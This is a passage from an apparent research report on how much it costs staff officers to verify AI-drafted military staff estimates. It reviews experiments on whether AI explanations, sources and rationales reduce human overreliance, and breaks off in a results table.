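# Verification cost and the effect of AI explanations on checking military staff estimates

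## What a staff estimate is and what checking one involves

A staff estimate is a military staff section's assessment of the facts, assumptions and conclusions in its field that bear on a commander's decision. The section updates it as the situation changes. Logistics officers estimate how long supplies will last, engineers estimate which ground will carry tanks, and intelligence officers estimate what the enemy can do. Some staffs now use a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write first drafts, and an officer has to check each draft before the commander acts on it.

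Suppose a model drafts this sentence for a logistics estimate: "The brigade can sustain the attack for 72 hours." A brigade is a force of several thousand soldiers. The sentence takes a few seconds to read. To find out whether it is true, a reviewer (the officer or analyst who checks an AI-drafted product before anyone uses it) would have to confirm at least:

- which units the model counted, and whether they include any that joined the brigade for this attack
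- how much fuel, ammunition, water and food those units hold, and how old the reports are
- how fast they will use each of these in this attack, on this ground and in this weather
- that the arithmetic is right, and that 72 hours is the figure for whatever runs out first
- whether the figure counts on resupply, and if so whether the trucks, drivers and open roads exist
- what the enemy could do to the trucks and roads
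- when the 72 hours start, and whether any reserve is left at the end of them

Some of these take a minute to check with the right report open, while others require radio calls to several battalions. Nobody can check the point about the enemy before the attack begins.

### The staff and its products

A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, plan and coordinate for a commander. US Army staffs divide this work into sections. The intelligence section describes the enemy's forces and their likely courses of action. A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out a mission, or one way the enemy might act. The operations section tracks the location and condition of friendly units and writes the plans and orders. The logistics section tracks supplies, transport and repairs and forecasts what the force will need. Engineers assess obstacles, bridges and routes.

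Each staff section keeps its own estimate, which Army manuals call a running estimate. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2* (Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, repeats the Army's list of what belongs in one: facts, assumptions, the status of friendly forces, enemy activities and capabilities, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. Staffs are supposed to update the estimate throughout the operation, but many put it away once they have analysed the mission, according to *Standing at the Edge of Chaos and Logic* (2022), an essay for Army officers from The Company Leader.

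*FM 3-0* (2022), the Army's field manual on operations, describes planning as normally beginning when orders arrive from a higher headquarters and continuing until the operation ends. The staff analyses the mission, develops courses of action, war-games them against the enemy's probable responses, compares them and recommends one. Estimates feed all of these steps. In the long written template that Villanueva and colleagues reproduce, a staff section sets out how terrain, weather and the enemy affect its field, compares what the force has with what it needs, and ranks the courses of action by how well it could support them. If one plan needs four days of attack and another needs two, the 72-hour sentence may therefore lead the staff to rule out the first before the commander has seen either.

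Commanders often get only the staff officer's conclusions or recommendations, and the officer may have done the whole estimate mentally, according to *Staff Estimates Overview*, an undated Army course text. Villanueva and colleagues complain that staffs brief raw data, such as quantities of supplies, and leave commanders without what they need to decide. They would shift briefings further toward conclusions, with a format that puts these first. In their example, a staff that adds 2 + 4 + 3 should brief the nine, but staff members must be able to produce the two, the four and the three on request so that someone can verify the result.

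An officer who got nine by adding three numbers can easily meet that condition. But a language model can give nine as its answer without any supporting figures, and the reviewer then has to find the three numbers before checking the total.

*ADP 5-0* (2012), a since-replaced edition of the Army's manual on the operations process, assigns commanders to drive that process and staffs to help them understand the situation and make decisions. Under Army command policy, commanders are responsible for everything their unit does or fails to do, and staff officers answer to them for their own section's work. A model cannot take over either responsibility, so an officer who forwards an AI-drafted estimate is as responsible for it as one who wrote it.

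### How widely the US military uses language models

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. The portal began with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. On September 22, 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, also quotes Mazol on plans to extend the newest models from the unclassified network to the secret and top-secret ones, which probably hold much of the material for a wartime estimate.

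Other official figures don't fit these. In June the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). He was probably counting everyone who had ever logged in, since the Department of War, the Defense Department's new name for itself, put that total at just over 1.6 million after the portal's first six months. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that much higher figure from the department's top AI officer only a day or so after Mazol spoke. The portal can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong. By Mazol's more cautious numbers, over half the workforce has tried the portal and about one person in six relies on it.

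None of this shows how many people use the portal to draft staff estimates. Harper describes it as a help with back-office functions and other tasks. Military schools provide better evidence about planning work. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a day in November 2025 when 32 students at the college tested courses of action in a war game run by an AI agent. Each turn, the students entered their plans and received about a page and a half on the results, including the enemy's reaction. They reviewed this and sent clarifications back to the agent. A turn took about 20 minutes on average, and the students completed nine in the day, compared with about two in a game with dice. A staff would typically have needed hours to produce the same output by hand. Hauck, who writes for the college's public affairs office, doesn't report how many errors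 the students caught or let through, so the exercise is good evidence of speed but very little evidence about checking.

Outside the United States, NATO's research organisation has a group studying military applications of language models. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a paper from Tampere University in Finland, mentions the group and reports on questioning Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and trying it on a few. Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. For logistics, it first suggested route planning and inventory management, but its answers to further questions described a language model on its own as suited instead to text analysis, answering questions and writing documents. Repeating one conversation on another day produced a different list of suggestions. The study was desk research with a model that is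 now several generations old, and it does not show that any European staff drafts its estimates with a language model.

### Four layers of an estimate

The 72-hour sentence contains four kinds of content, so some parts of it are much harder to check than others. The fuel figures below are invented round numbers.

| Layer | In the 72-hour sentence | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded fact | The brigade has 180,000 gallons of fuel | Compare it with the latest report, and look at the report's age |
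| Calculation | 180,000 gallons ÷ 60,000 gallons a day = 3 days | Do it again |
| Assumption | The attack will use 60,000 gallons a day, and no resupply will arrive | Ask whether it is stated, reasonable and necessary |
| Judgement | Three days of fuel is enough to call the attack sustainable | Have an experienced officer form a separate view and compare |

If 30,000 of the gallons are in trucks that have not arrived, the brigade has 150,000 gallons and can attack for 60 hours. If all the fuel is there but the vehicles burn 80,000 gallons a day because the route crosses soft ground, the brigade can attack for 54 hours. The division in the draft is correct in both cases, so a reviewer who only repeated it would approve a figure that is 12 or 18 hours too high.

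The Army's list of contents has headings for facts, assumptions and conclusions but none for calculations. Calculations deserve their own layer because a reviewer can check them completely from the inputs alone. Assumptions are the least checkable. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* says that all planning rests on imperfect knowledge and assumptions about the future. A reviewer can judge only whether an assumption is sensible to plan on, since only later events will show whether it was true.

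A fact in an estimate can also become an assumption as time passes. The U.S. Army's *Modification of the planning process for sustainers part 2* recommends that logistics officers building an estimate work out how they will get each piece of information, how long it will stay useful and what they will assume where verified data is missing. For example, a morning fuel count shows how much fuel a brigade had at that time. Anyone who uses that count to plan in the evening, in the middle of an attack, is assuming that the brigade has burned as much fuel as it expected to.

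### What counts as an explanation

Officers who want to check an AI's draft often ask the model for an explanation, which can take several forms.

The most common kind of AI explanation is a rationale, which is prose that explains or justifies the model's answer. For example, the rationale for an estimate that supplies will last three days might be that the brigade enters the attack with full stocks and resistance should be light. A reviewer can judge from this whether the reasoning is coherent, but not whether the stocks are actually full.

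A source passage or a link is more useful for that. A link might lead to the brigade's latest LOGSTAT, the logistics status report in which a unit lists what it has on hand and what it expects to need. The reviewer can compare the number in the draft with the one in the report if the link works and the reviewer has permission to open the file.

Unlike a rationale, a written-out calculation shows the inputs and steps, so anyone can repeat it and spot a strange input. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a war game at the US Army War College in May 2025 where the staff tried out Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI. When asked for movement times, Donovan guessed from its database instead of calculating them. That was one system a year and a half ago, and a model that can run code doesn't need to guess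 at arithmetic. But a guessed movement time looks the same on the page as a calculated one, and a plausible rationale can accompany either. If the distance, speed and division are written out, a reviewer can test the answer however the model produced it.

Finally, a model may attach a confidence level to a claim, such as 90% for the 72-hour figure. This gives the reviewer nothing to inspect, but it can help them decide which claims to check first, though only if about nine in ten of the model's past claims at 90% confidence were right.

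### The cost of checking, and two ways to get it wrong

Production cost is the time and effort needed to make a product, or answer a question, without the AI. Verification cost is the time, effort and access needed to check whether a finished product or claim is correct. The cost ratio is verification cost divided by production cost. If a logistics officer needs two hours to work out the brigade's endurance by hand and 20 minutes to check a draft properly, the ratio is 20/120, or about 0.17. If the reports behind the draft are missing and the reviewer has to call each battalion, the check might take 90 minutes, which would raise the ratio to 0.75.

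The ratio limits how much time the AI can save. Even if the draft takes no time to produce, a staff that checks it fully saves at most one minus the ratio, or 83% of the officer's time in the first case and 25% in the second. Correcting errors reduces the saving further. At a ratio of one or more, the staff would do as well to write the estimate itself. The definition includes access because more time can't always make up for a lack of it. A reviewer without clearance for the intelligence behind an enemy estimate cannot verify it, however long they spend.

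Reading a draft takes much less work than verifying it, so a busy reviewer will be tempted to read it, find it sensible and sign it. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. In experiments, such as those in which people solved mazes with an AI's advice, researchers measure it as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. The staff then wastes hours redoing sound work, and the commander may give up a plan that the brigade could have supported.

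The two rates have to be read together. If a draft has 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, a reviewer who accepts 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones has an overreliance rate of 40% and an underreliance rate of 5%. That reviewer has judged 88 claims correctly. A reviewer who signs without checking anything judges 80 correctly, which sounds nearly as good, but sends the commander all 20 errors.

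## When people check an AI's answer and when they accept it

Experiments have mostly not shown that explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Researchers had hoped that people who saw an AI's reasoning would notice when it was bad and reject the answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people three sets of problems and an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations only made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

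*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that overreliance is at least partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by being right, mostly without noticing, and accept the answer when checking takes too much effort for what it brings. A competing view is that overreliance may just be how minds work. An explanation makes an answer look trustworthy, or puts it in the reader's head before they have thought about the problem, and they go along with it. If that were the whole story, a logistics officer who asked for a rationale with the 72-hour figure would often be worse off for having it.

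On this account, someone given an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it, with or without an explanation. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations in earlier experiments mostly didn't do this. In one experiment, reading the AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people guessed the calories in a photo of food, and to check the explanation they had to guess the calories in each ingredient and add them up. In both cases the explanation saved little effort, so people had little reason to use it.

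### Five experiments with mazes

To test this, the team used mazes, which they could make harder without making the explanation much harder to check. Across five experiments, 731 online workers picked which of four possible exits they thought a path from the start could reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

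Before the test, participants practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had got it right. They got no feedback during the test. The researchers never told them how accurate the AI was and always called its answers suggestions, to measure the effect of effort while limiting the influence of trust as far as possible.

The first experiment, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Larger mazes take far more work to solve, but checking a highlighted path for walls stays fairly easy. Without explanations, people accepted wrong exits much more often in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes, but in the large ones it reduced overreliance, and people also chose the right exit more often overall.

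The evidence is strongest for the large mazes, where the estimated effect was 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 0.89 to 2.76. If those units are log-odds, as seems likely for a yes-or-no outcome, people without the highlighted path had nearly six times the odds of accepting a wrong exit. In the medium mazes the estimate was 0.92, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted an effect there and didn't find one, but the interval is so wide that the experiment could have missed a real benefit because it was too small. The interval for the small mazes is also wide, so the finding that explanations do nothing for easy tasks is less certain than it sounds.

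Next the team gave the same explanation in a form that was harder to use. Another 170 people got the AI's path as written directions ("left, up, right, up") next to the maze and had to trace them word by word to find the wall. They accepted wrong exits more often than people who had seen the highlighted line, in both medium and large mazes, and about as often as people who had seen no explanation. This is probably the most relevant result for a staff officer, since a language model's rationale is also text that the reader has to compare with something else, such as a map or a supply report.

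The third experiment used only large mazes and made the AI's errors easier to see. For 16 people, the highlighted line stopped at the wall that the AI had crossed. For 15 others, it continued past the wall in blue. The shortened line did better than no explanation but not clearly better than the ordinary highlight. With the blue line, overreliance fell to zero, but 15 people is a very small group. If 18% of all such workers would have accepted at least one wrong exit, a group of 15 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The blue line also required software that could detect where the AI had gone wrong, and such software could just withhold the answer. Still, the experiment suggests that people reject a wrong answer once they can see the error, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations only make people complacent.

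In the fourth experiment, 114 participants worked on large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. Highlighted paths also reduced overreliance again, this time in a new group of people, so that finding has more support than any other in the paper.

Later research on incentives is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), money at stake made people more likely to override an AI's advice, which fits the account. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet they used the advice less well and made more mistakes. The threat of a loss may rattle people rather than motivate them as a bonus does.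 The situation of an officer who answers to a commander for an estimate is arguably more like facing a loss than earning a bonus.

The last experiment put a price on explanations. Each of 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and an explanation, for fewer credits. The second offer started at 50, rose when they refused it and fell when they took it, until the two options were worth about the same to them. The credits they were willing to give up measure how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. (Nineteen credits came to roughly two cents.)

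These prices go in the direction the account predicts, but they measure what people like, and someone could like an explanation because it lets them stop thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves cite a warning sign from *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which tested designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's answer. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

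### The choice as arithmetic

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words and don't give an equation. The formula below is a simple illustration added for this report, with invented numbers and everything measured in minutes.

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, and L the loss from acting on a wrong answer. Let d be the production cost, and h the probability that a person who does the task alone gets it wrong. Let v be the verification cost, and q the detection rate, which is the probability that a check finds an error when there is one.

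Someone who relies on the AI spends no effort up front but suffers the loss whenever the AI is wrong, so the average cost is pL. Doing the task alone costs d + hL. Checking costs v + p(1−q)L + pqd, where the three terms are the check itself, the loss from errors it misses, and the work of redoing the task when it finds an error.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, as in the mazes, and a wrong answer wastes 300 minutes. The task takes 60 minutes by hand, with a 5% chance of a mistake, and a check finds 90% of errors.

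| Strategy | Average cost | If a check takes 10 minutes | If a check takes 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the AI | pL | 60 | 60 |
| Do the task alone | d + hL | 75 | 75 |
| Check the answer | v + p(1−q)L + pqd | 26.8 | 66.8 |

Checking the answer is easily the best option when it takes 10 minutes, but when it takes 50, the best option is to accept the answer unread, even though one answer in five is wrong. A person who did that would look careless but would be making a reasonable choice.

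Checking is better than relying on the AI whenever v is less than pq(L − d). With these numbers, the limit is 43.2 minutes, or a cost ratio of 0.72. Higher stakes raise the limit, much as the bonus did in the mazes, so a 50-minute check becomes worthwhile once a wrong answer means losing more than about 338 minutes. The limit falls as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI were wrong only 4% of the time, even the 10-minute check would take slightly more time than it saved.

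The detection rate matters as much as the AI's error rate because the formula for the limit multiplies the two. If a check finds only 20% of errors, the limit falls to 9.6 minutes, and a 10-minute check is no longer worth doing. Spending ten minutes reading a fluent rationale without questioning it may well catch too few errors to be worthwhile.

The formula assumes that a check never rejects a right answer and that whoever redoes a rejected answer gets it right. Neither assumption is safe in a busy headquarters. The formula also uses actual costs, while people act on the costs they perceive. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

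A bigger problem is that the person who checks an estimate isn't always the person harmed if it's wrong. If a reviewer signs a bad fuel estimate, the reviewer may get a reprimand, while the brigade runs out of fuel. L is much smaller for the reviewer than for the brigade, so a reviewer who considers only the personal consequences will check less than the brigade needs. The maze experiments provide no direct evidence on this, because the same person checked the answers and earned the bonus.

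### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further than Vasconcelos and colleagues. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

They compare the mazes to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One such problem is to colour each point in a network red, green or blue so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. Similarly, when an AI highlights a path through a maze, it has already done the search, and the person only has to check whether the path crosses any walls.

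Experiments usually test a different kind of explanation, one that shows which words or factors most influenced the AI. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will wrongly agree with the AI. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born and the highlighted text is a sentence from a trusted source that gives the city as Ulm, the highlight is enough to settle the question.

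Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task from earlier research. For each, they record whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not allow verification. People and AI together did better than either alone in only three of those, and in those three they also did so when the AI gave just its answer and a confidence score. In the other five cases, which include the mazes, the explanation allowed verification, and people and AI together did better than either alone every time.

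This split may be a little too neat. Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so there is a risk that they called an explanation verifiable because it helped, which would be circular. They also admit that the theory may seem self-evident. Still, the film review and the Einstein question show that one can often tell in advance whether an explanation allows verification, by asking what a reader would know for certain after reading only the explanation.

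A check can also show that the AI's argument is wrong without showing that its answer is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is bad, but another route might still reach the same exit. Likewise, if a reviewer finds that the 72-hour estimate counted fuel trucks that haven't arrived, the argument for 72 hours fails. The brigade might still last that long if it burns less fuel than the draft assumed.

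Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the closest. They predict that highlighting only the path to the AI's choice would help little, because it shows nothing about the other two exits, but that highlighting paths to all three would help a lot. They didn't test this. If they are right, a draft that justifies only the course of action it recommends would do very little to help a reviewer check that recommendation.

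Some answers depend on things nobody can know yet. Fok and Weld's example is predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a forecast of what an enemy commander will do next has the same problem. An explanation can show that such a forecast rests on a false report, but it can't show that the forecast is right.

Fok and Weld also criticize how researchers measure overreliance. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, and that answer is the one in 100,000 that is wrong, the standard measure counts this as overreliance. Fok and Weld would call it a sensible decision with an unlucky result, and would rather ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. This matters for anyone who later reviews a staff's mistakes. An error that got through shows that a check failed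 or didn't happen, but whether the person who accepted the answer should have checked it depends on what they could have known about the AI's error rate, the stakes and the time a check would take.

### Two kinds of difficulty

An experiment from Munich seems to contradict the maze results. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones.

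The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI gave its answer above the text. For about half the participants, it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that answer. The researchers picked 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and each participant saw five of these and 14 that it got right.

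Zhang and colleagues measured a biography's difficulty by how much people agreed on the profession when they had no AI. The score was 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if their answers were spread evenly over all five. A biography counted as easy if more than 80% of people gave the same answer, and as hard if fewer than 60% did.

People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as the decisions got harder, with or without highlights. On the easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies the highlights may have led people to accept slightly more wrong answers. This change in the highlights' effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and it was not significant when the researchers counted right answers instead of accepted wrong ones. When the AI was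 wrong, people who saw highlights did worse than people with no AI, even on the easy biographies.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two experiments use different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a lot of work, but it has one clear answer that anyone can find with enough effort. A biography is hard when two or three professions are plausible. It takes no more work to read than an easy one, and rereading it doesn't help much.

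The formula shows why the results differ. Making a maze larger raises d much more than v, so the ratio of v to d falls and checking becomes more worthwhile. Making a biography more ambiguous changes d and v little, since the person reads the same few lines either way, but it lowers q, because a reader who doesn't know the answer has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. The highlights don't solve this problem, because they show what influenced the AI, not what the person in the biography does for a living. Both results therefore fit Fok and Weld's argument, and "explanations help with hard tasks" is a bad summary of the maze experiments.

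Some staff tasks are difficult because they are large, and others because they are ambiguous. Adding up fuel from 40 reports is like solving a large maze, while deciding whether three days of fuel is enough for an attack is more like interpreting an ambiguous biography.

Other experiments suggest that explanations work poorly when people have to use judgement. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate job applicants with the help of an algorithm that scored half of the applicants 40% too low. People who got explanations corrected those scores less than people who got none. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several forms of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. None reduced overreliance and some increased it, though people finished faster. They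 may have used the explanations to save time rather than to check the AI's answers.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but perhaps less than one would hope. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors accepted it 66% of the time and the online workers about 76%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

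### How far the maze results reach

No independent team seems to have rerun the maze experiments with new participants. Leguy, Jean and colleagues (2025), in *WebXAII*, rebuilt the procedure and screens to demonstrate their software for such studies, but they weren't trying to repeat the results.

The closest thing to a replication is *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Each person got a suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one, or none. The partial explanations were meant to make people think harder by leaving them some of the work. They reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This supports the main maze finding on two new tasks, one of which uses text. It also counts against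 giving reviewers less information to keep them alert, at least when the full explanation is easy to check. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most tests of such methods have lasted a single session. As a result, nobody knows much about how people behave after months of reviewing drafts.

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had less success with a similar design that used questions about Wikipedia articles. Participants read one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The team saw no large effect, stopped early and didn't report the numbers. They think the five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants said they had skimmed for key words. That explanation is plausible and fits the cost-benefit account, but they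 came up with it after seeing the result. The task is also much closer to a staff officer's work than solving a maze, because it involves reading text to check a claim.

Small changes to the screen, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, also affected the results in pilot tests. The stakes were low, with a bonus of at most 50 cents for a correct maze. Some participants said they enjoyed the puzzles, while most officers probably don't enjoy checking a supply table in the middle of the night.

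The most serious limit is that every wrong path in the maze experiments visibly crossed a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations this way so that bad ones wouldn't confound the results, and they acknowledge that real AI systems don't provide such ideal explanations. Anyone who followed the line carefully was bound to find the error, so q was close to 1 for everyone who made the effort. The experiments show what people do when an easy check is also reliable.

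A written rationale doesn't necessarily make an error visible. If a rationale for the 72-hour estimate wrongly assumes full stocks, an officer can follow every step and find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Only the supply report would reveal the error, and the rationale doesn't make that report any easier to check. Experiments with language-model rationales are therefore a harder test of whether explanations help.

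## What language-model explanations do to error detection

Bakdash and Kantarcioglu (2026) note from earlier research that people generally find a language model's explanations understandable, trustworthy and convincing. Much less is known about whether the explanations help people notice wrong answers. In the experiments so far, explanations tend to make errors harder to notice when they replace the source, but seem to do little harm when they appear beside it.

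### The full source, a few passages or a rationale

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's science agency CSIRO, tested a task fairly similar to checking a staff estimate. A language model read three news articles about threatened animals and answered five questions on each, such as where the study took place and what it found. The researchers then asked 162 online participants to judge whether each of the 15 answers was correct. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

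The researchers told the model to write plausible but false answers, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail. One article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The false answer was that the feeding had raised breeding success by 35%, which sounds just as likely to anyone who hasn't read the article.

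One group of 54 people got the full article, which only they could open and search. Another group got the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer. The third got a rationale written by a language model that had read the article. The instructions described the rationale as a different AI's check of the answer, but the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer. Sometimes the model explained that the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those rationales.

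| | Full article | Three passages | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Out of 100 answers, the rationale group accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. It must therefore have accepted about 69 of the 70 right answers and about 18 of the 30 wrong ones.

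The rationale group caught far fewer of the wrong answers than the full-article group, and the difference was statistically significant. Overall accuracy differed by only five points, which was not significant (p = 0.08). Most answers were right, so missing more of the wrong ones had little effect on overall accuracy.

The rationale did save time, about 45% per judgement compared with the full article. It didn't save any per error caught. By the figures in the table, people spent roughly 209 seconds of checking for each error they found with a rationale, 207 with the full article and 136 with the passages. (These are rough, because Irons and colleagues timed only the judgements that people got right.)

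People in the rationale group didn't seem to know they were missing more errors, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. The rationale group also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.1 for the full-article group. However, they trusted the rationales no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

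When an answer was a single fact, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. When it was a list or a summary, the rationale group was less accurate than the full-article group and accepted many more answers than either of the others. The passages group accepted fewer of these answers than the full-article group, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. Irons and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. If the pattern holds, a rationale is most likely to mislead on claims that combine many facts, such as "the brigade can sustain the attack for 72 hours", and these are also the claims a busy reviewer would most like help with.

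The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data, and a logistics officer might read a rationale more suspiciously. The false answers were entirely false, whereas a language model's output is often partly right, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A paragraph with four true figures and one false one is probably harder to reject. The participants' sources were also short news articles. A reviewer with 40 supply reports to search would spend much longer on the full source than they did, so passages might save more time than they did in this study.

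### When the evidence is one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm from explanations when readers could also open the evidence. Each of their 208 participants reviewed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. An AI judged each claim true or false, stated how certain it was, and was wrong half the time. One group saw only the verdict and certainty. A second also saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. Everyone had five minutes per claim and could open, on the same screen, the two documents the AI had used.

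People accepted the AI's wrong verdicts 36% of the time with no explanation, 39% with a rationale and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but these differences were not statistically significant. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. People with explanations therefore read less and did about as well, which is a benefit if it holds up over longer use.

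Some participants found mistakes by comparing an explanation with the documents and noticing where the AI had misread them. Nobody could have found these mistakes from the explanation alone.

However, the task made it easy to be cautious. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they never had to decide that the AI was wrong, and they also asked for more research on about 27% of the correct verdicts. A staff that has to issue an order in two hours can't ask for more research very often. Warren and colleagues had also changed the task after a small pilot. People in the pilot were asked to judge the claims themselves, and they concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, which is arguably what a reviewer should do.

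Kim, Vaughan, Liao, Lombrozo and Russakovsky (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They first had people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations, contradictions within the explanations, and sources influenced whether people relied on the responses. The team then tested these three features in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Sources and contradictions made them rely less on the wrong ones.

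A reader can spot a contradiction in a rationale without knowing the answer, much as they can see that a maze path crosses a wall. The effect of sources is harder to explain, since participants clicked on them only 22 to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources helped partly because they looked credible. Kim and colleagues chose the links and made sure they contained correct information, but a model that picks its own links might cite a supply report that is a week old or doesn't contain the figure. A reviewer who sees a LOGSTAT cited next to a number but doesn't open the file therefore learns very little about whether the number is right.

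People opened the evidence much more often in the fact-checking study, where it was on the same screen, than in the study where they had to follow a link to it. Other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap, but the extra effort of leaving the page probably contributed.

### Readers who can't solve the problem themselves

Sometimes a reviewer has no source to check and doesn't know enough to work out the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recreated this situation using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the science but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

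Participants were in five groups of 25. The first saw only the model's answer, and the second also saw a rationale arguing that the answer was correct. The third saw the reasoning trace (the text that a model generates while working towards its answer), and the fourth saw a summary of it. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
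|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Rationale for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

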